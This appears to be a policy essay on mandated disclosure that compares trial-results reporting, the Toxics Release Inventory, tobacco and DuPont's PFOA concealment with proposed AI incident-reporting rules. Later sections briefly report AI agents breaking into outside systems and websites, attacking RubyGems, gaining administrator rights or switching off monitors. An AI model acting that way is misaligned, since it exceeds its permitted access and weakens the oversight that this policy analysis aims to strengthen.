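Since 2007, US law has required many clinical trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting their main data. A rule that took effect in 2017 specified which trials the law covers. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (The Lancet, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre tracked the register from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time. Including late reports, 2,686 (63.8%) had reported, and the other 1,523 had posted no results. The share reporting on time had stopped rising by July 2018.

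The government could fine a sponsor, the organisation responsible for a trial, more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. Fines for all 1,523 would have exceeded $15 million a day, but DeVito and colleagues found no sign of enforcement.

FDA (2026) estimates that 29.6% of the trials that probably have to report have posted no results. That share appears to have fallen from 36% in 2019, although the FDA may have counted trials differently. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and only eight formal notices since 2021.

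Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable trial results. Wicks and Clissold think most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. DeVito and colleagues' figures partly support this explanation. Companies reported more reliably than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, even though companies usually have more money at stake. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, with 31.4% reported on time. But once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if its sponsor was a company, which is consistent with deliberate withholding.

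### Pollution after publication

The Toxics Release Inventory is the usual example of successful mandated disclosure. Since 1987, American factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, although the inventory sets no limits on pollution. EPA (2025) published the 2024 figures for more than 21,000 sites, and EPA's *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities* shows that the list of chemicals is still growing.

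Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, doubts that publication caused most of the reduction in toxic releases. Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. Bui matched oil refineries' reported releases with census data on each plant, including its spending on controlling ordinary air pollution, which the government already limited. The refineries had become much cleaner, but toxic releases were lower where refineries spent more on controlling ordinary pollution, where local limits on it were stricter, and in states with specific targets for toxic chemicals. Bui concludes that the inventory probably worked mainly by giving state and local officials figures to act on.

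Earlier studies had found that heavy polluters' shares fell when the EPA released the data. But all the companies' figures came out on the same day, so other news that day could have moved their shares together. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' shares. Home buyers may pay more attention to the data than investors do. *Toxic Assets* (2012) reports that when power plants and some other industries joined the inventory in 1998, median house prices in affected areas fell by 2–3%, a loss borne by the polluters' neighbours.

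The companies also supply the figures themselves. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors, which didn't always show the large drops that companies claimed. They also checked the reported numbers against Benford's law, a pattern found in many real sets of measurements, in which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid didn't fit the pattern, which suggests that plants weren't giving accurate estimates.

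Publishing even accurate totals can encourage companies to make changes that do little to reduce harm. *Information Disclosure Policy*, by Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, found that companies released fewer pounds of chemicals when states publicised local figures, but that this had little effect on health risks. A plant can cut its total by releasing less of a heavy but fairly harmless chemical. AI transparency scores that weight every fact equally have the same weakness.

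Reporting thresholds can also shift harm to activities that fall below them. Since 2010, US plants that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions publicly. Researchers compared power plants above and below the threshold before and after the rule, and found that emission rates at the reporting plants fell by about 7%. But emission rates rose at smaller plants owned by the same companies, by between 25% and 60% according to the Niskanen Center, and the companies as a whole showed no improvement. An AI company that has to publish risk results only for released models could similarly keep its riskiest work internal.

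### The argument that disclosure usually fails

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandated disclosure usually fails because too much has to go right. Lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them clearly, and readers have to notice, understand and use them. Most people facing a mortgage form or a website's terms do none of these three things, and each new disclosure competes with all the others for their attention. Lawmakers keep passing such rules because the rules seem cheap and offend few people.

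Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is convincing about mortgage forms, and it probably applies to any plan to protect ordinary chatbot users with a long system card. It is much less convincing about a notice to a nuclear regulator, whose staff are trained to understand it and have the power to act. The argument mainly concerns disclosure meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar decisions. Critics also reply that a few expert readers can act on everyone's behalf, and that companies may change their conduct before anyone reads the document. The review by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman found that the effect on companies was stronger.

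*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* describes how lawmakers passed many similar environmental rules because the inventory seemed to work. If Bui is right about refineries, the publication requirement they copied may have been the less important part of the policy. Publication seems to have helped most where officials could also use other powers.

### Tobacco, DuPont and PFOA

Cigarette makers had no general duty to report the dangers of their products, and they concealed them. The Guardian's *Chemical industry used big tobacco’s tactics to conceal evidence of PFAS risks* recounts that a 1953 paper for RJ Reynolds described possible cancer-causing agents in tobacco. The paper stayed hidden for decades, while cigarette makers publicly rejected "the idea that there are harmful agents in tobacco".

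The tobacco industry also trained people to defend it. *INDRA* (2026) presents an AI tool for searching corporate archives and uses it to study the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", which the Tobacco Institute ran for employees and allies. A search for the college's name returned 2,936 documents. Industry lawyers also organised seminars on "caution in writing", presumably to limit what opponents could find.

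*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that litigation eventually brought out the tobacco companies' information, and that a settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. By then, smokers had gone decades without that information. The report cites this as a reason to require earlier disclosure from AI companies, and argues that openness might also protect them from some lawsuits.

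DuPont, by contrast, already had a legal duty to report chemical dangers. It used PFOA, which it called C8, to make Teflon. In April 1981 it told workers that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at Du Pont". Undark (2023) reports that an internal document from the same month recorded birth defects in the children of two of eight pregnant women who had worked in C8 production. The company moved women away from the work but didn't publish the cases or tell the workers about them.

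Eight pregnancies are too few to prove that a chemical causes birth defects. If the usual rate is about 3%, two or more cases among eight births would happen by chance about 2% of the time. DuPont's lawyers could therefore have defended the word "caused". But the law requires disclosure before there is proof, and a worker deciding whether to have a child would have wanted to know about the two cases. The meaning of DuPont's statement depended on how much evidence the company expected readers to demand, as it does when an AI company says it has no strong evidence of misuse.

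It took the EPA about 20 years to learn what DuPont had withheld, which it did largely through a lawsuit by a West Virginia farmer. The EPA alleged, among other things, that DuPont had failed to report 1981 evidence that PFOA passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. Lamontagne, writing for the University of California, reports that the industry had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before the public did. A duty to report existed for most of that time, but it depended on the company to notify the EPA.

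### How companies manage harmful information

Companies can hide a danger in other ways than by concealing documents. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, uses the history of tobacco, medicines and chemicals to identify four types of practice. The table applies their classification to tobacco, DuPont and some recent conduct by AI companies. The AI examples may all have innocent explanations, so the last column gives one for each.

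| Type of practice | Tobacco or chemicals | Possible AI example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing what research happens | Cigarette makers funded favourable science | None of nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model by mid-2026 | Trials are slow and models change quickly |
| Controlling who sees the results | DuPont didn't tell workers about the birth defects | Google said nothing publicly about Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper approached it | Google may have told the affected companies privately |
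| Shaping which evidence people trust | The Tobacco Institute trained allies to make its case | OpenAI chose the dates and questions for an outside inquiry | A limited inquiry is better than none |
| Avoiding recognition of a risk | Lawyers taught staff to be careful what they wrote | OpenAI said it couldn't confirm that its agents had attacked RubyGems | The records may not settle what happened |

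The classification is useful because a disclosure law deals mainly with who sees the results, and a company can obey one perfectly by never running a revealing test. Ezell and Bucknall's seven groups of remedies therefore go further:

- better oversight of companies' science
- changes to rules on liability and immunity
- risk assessment by outsiders
- limits on confidentiality
- protection for people who report risks
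- wider legal privileges
- mandatory experiments

Some of these measures could conflict. A legal privilege that keeps internal reviews out of court may encourage engineers to write down their doubts, but it also creates a new kind of confidential document. Victims of tobacco and PFOA won their cases partly with documents that such a privilege might have kept out. Mandatory experiments don't have this drawback, though someone has to decide which ones are worth requiring.

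### AI's rules beside the older ones

AI incident rules resemble the older ones in several ways, and may borrow from them. California ordinarily allows 15 days to report an incident, the same as for a serious drug reaction, but much less when death or injury is imminent. The EU, like the FDA, doesn't treat a report as an admission of fault.

Some of the AI duties are stronger than those in other industries. Large developers in California have to publish risk results by the day they release a model, while drug trial sponsors can wait a year to publish theirs. An employee who reports anonymously inside one of those AI companies should get monthly updates. The EPA's chemicals policy sets no such schedule, but under it companies are expected to tell the employee whether they passed the information on. If they didn't, they must tell the employee about the right to go to the EPA directly. AI companies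 could add similar notices to their whistleblowing policies now.

The triggers for AI incident reports are much weaker. Most of California's categories apply only if someone is hurt, whereas a drug company has to report a worrying result in mice. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI's responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system, which could have disabled the company's safeguards. Under a version of the nuclear rules, OpenAI would have had to notify a regulator within eight hours, before it restarted its tests on July 7. A full written report would have been due by September 3, a deadline OpenAI could have met, since it published its technical report on August 26. But it had no duty to give the short, early notice that might have led someone to question the restart.

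The chemical industry's 30-day reporting deadline would be too long for AI. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach after documenting it, and might still have met that deadline.

A drug company also has to warn everyone running a trial of the same drug. An equivalent AI rule would require developers to warn partners and assessors with access to the same model, so they could watch for the same behaviour. Trial registration is public, so DeVito and colleagues could name the sponsors that broke the law. Outsiders can't check confidential AI incident reports this way. Publishing even the date and category of each report would let them notice when a known incident was missing.

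The comparison is weakest where the older rules depend on agreed definitions. Engineers broadly agree on what counts as a failed engine, and applying a $25,000 damage threshold takes only a repair estimate. AI companies don't yet agree on whether a confused model that breaks into a website has failed. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry's own body, wants reporting schemes tailored to specific impacts and outcomes. Wanting precision is reasonable, but a rule limited to impacts would leave out the near misses that make nuclear reporting useful. Regulators could instead list events that staff can recognise without first deciding whether the model was deceptive, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission, gaining administrator rights or switching off a monitor.

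The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands of others, but a report about an unusual training method might identify the company to any informed reader, and the employee to her colleagues. Having so few developers also leaves regulators with few cases to learn from. A reviewer of drug reactions can compare thousands of patients, but few AI break-ins from 2026 are known.

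AI products also change much faster than reactors. A 60-day report on a reactor describes a machine that will probably run for decades, but an AI company may replace a model within those 60 days. Yearly figures like the Toxics Release Inventory's would often describe systems that nobody uses anymore. This is a reason to prefer short early notices and to focus later reports on the company's monitoring and security, which usually outlast any one model.

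Finally, a description of how someone got around a model's safeguards may help the next attacker, whereas a description of how an engine failed rarely helps anyone crash an aircraft. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general lessons widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also thought safe harbours could bring risks to light sooner. The SEC's cyber rule already limits detail in a similar way, by requiring a company to disclose an incident but letting it leave out technical details that would hamper its response. An AI rule could let companies leave out dangerous details, provided the regulator gets the full version and can check that they are dangerous and not merely embarrassing.
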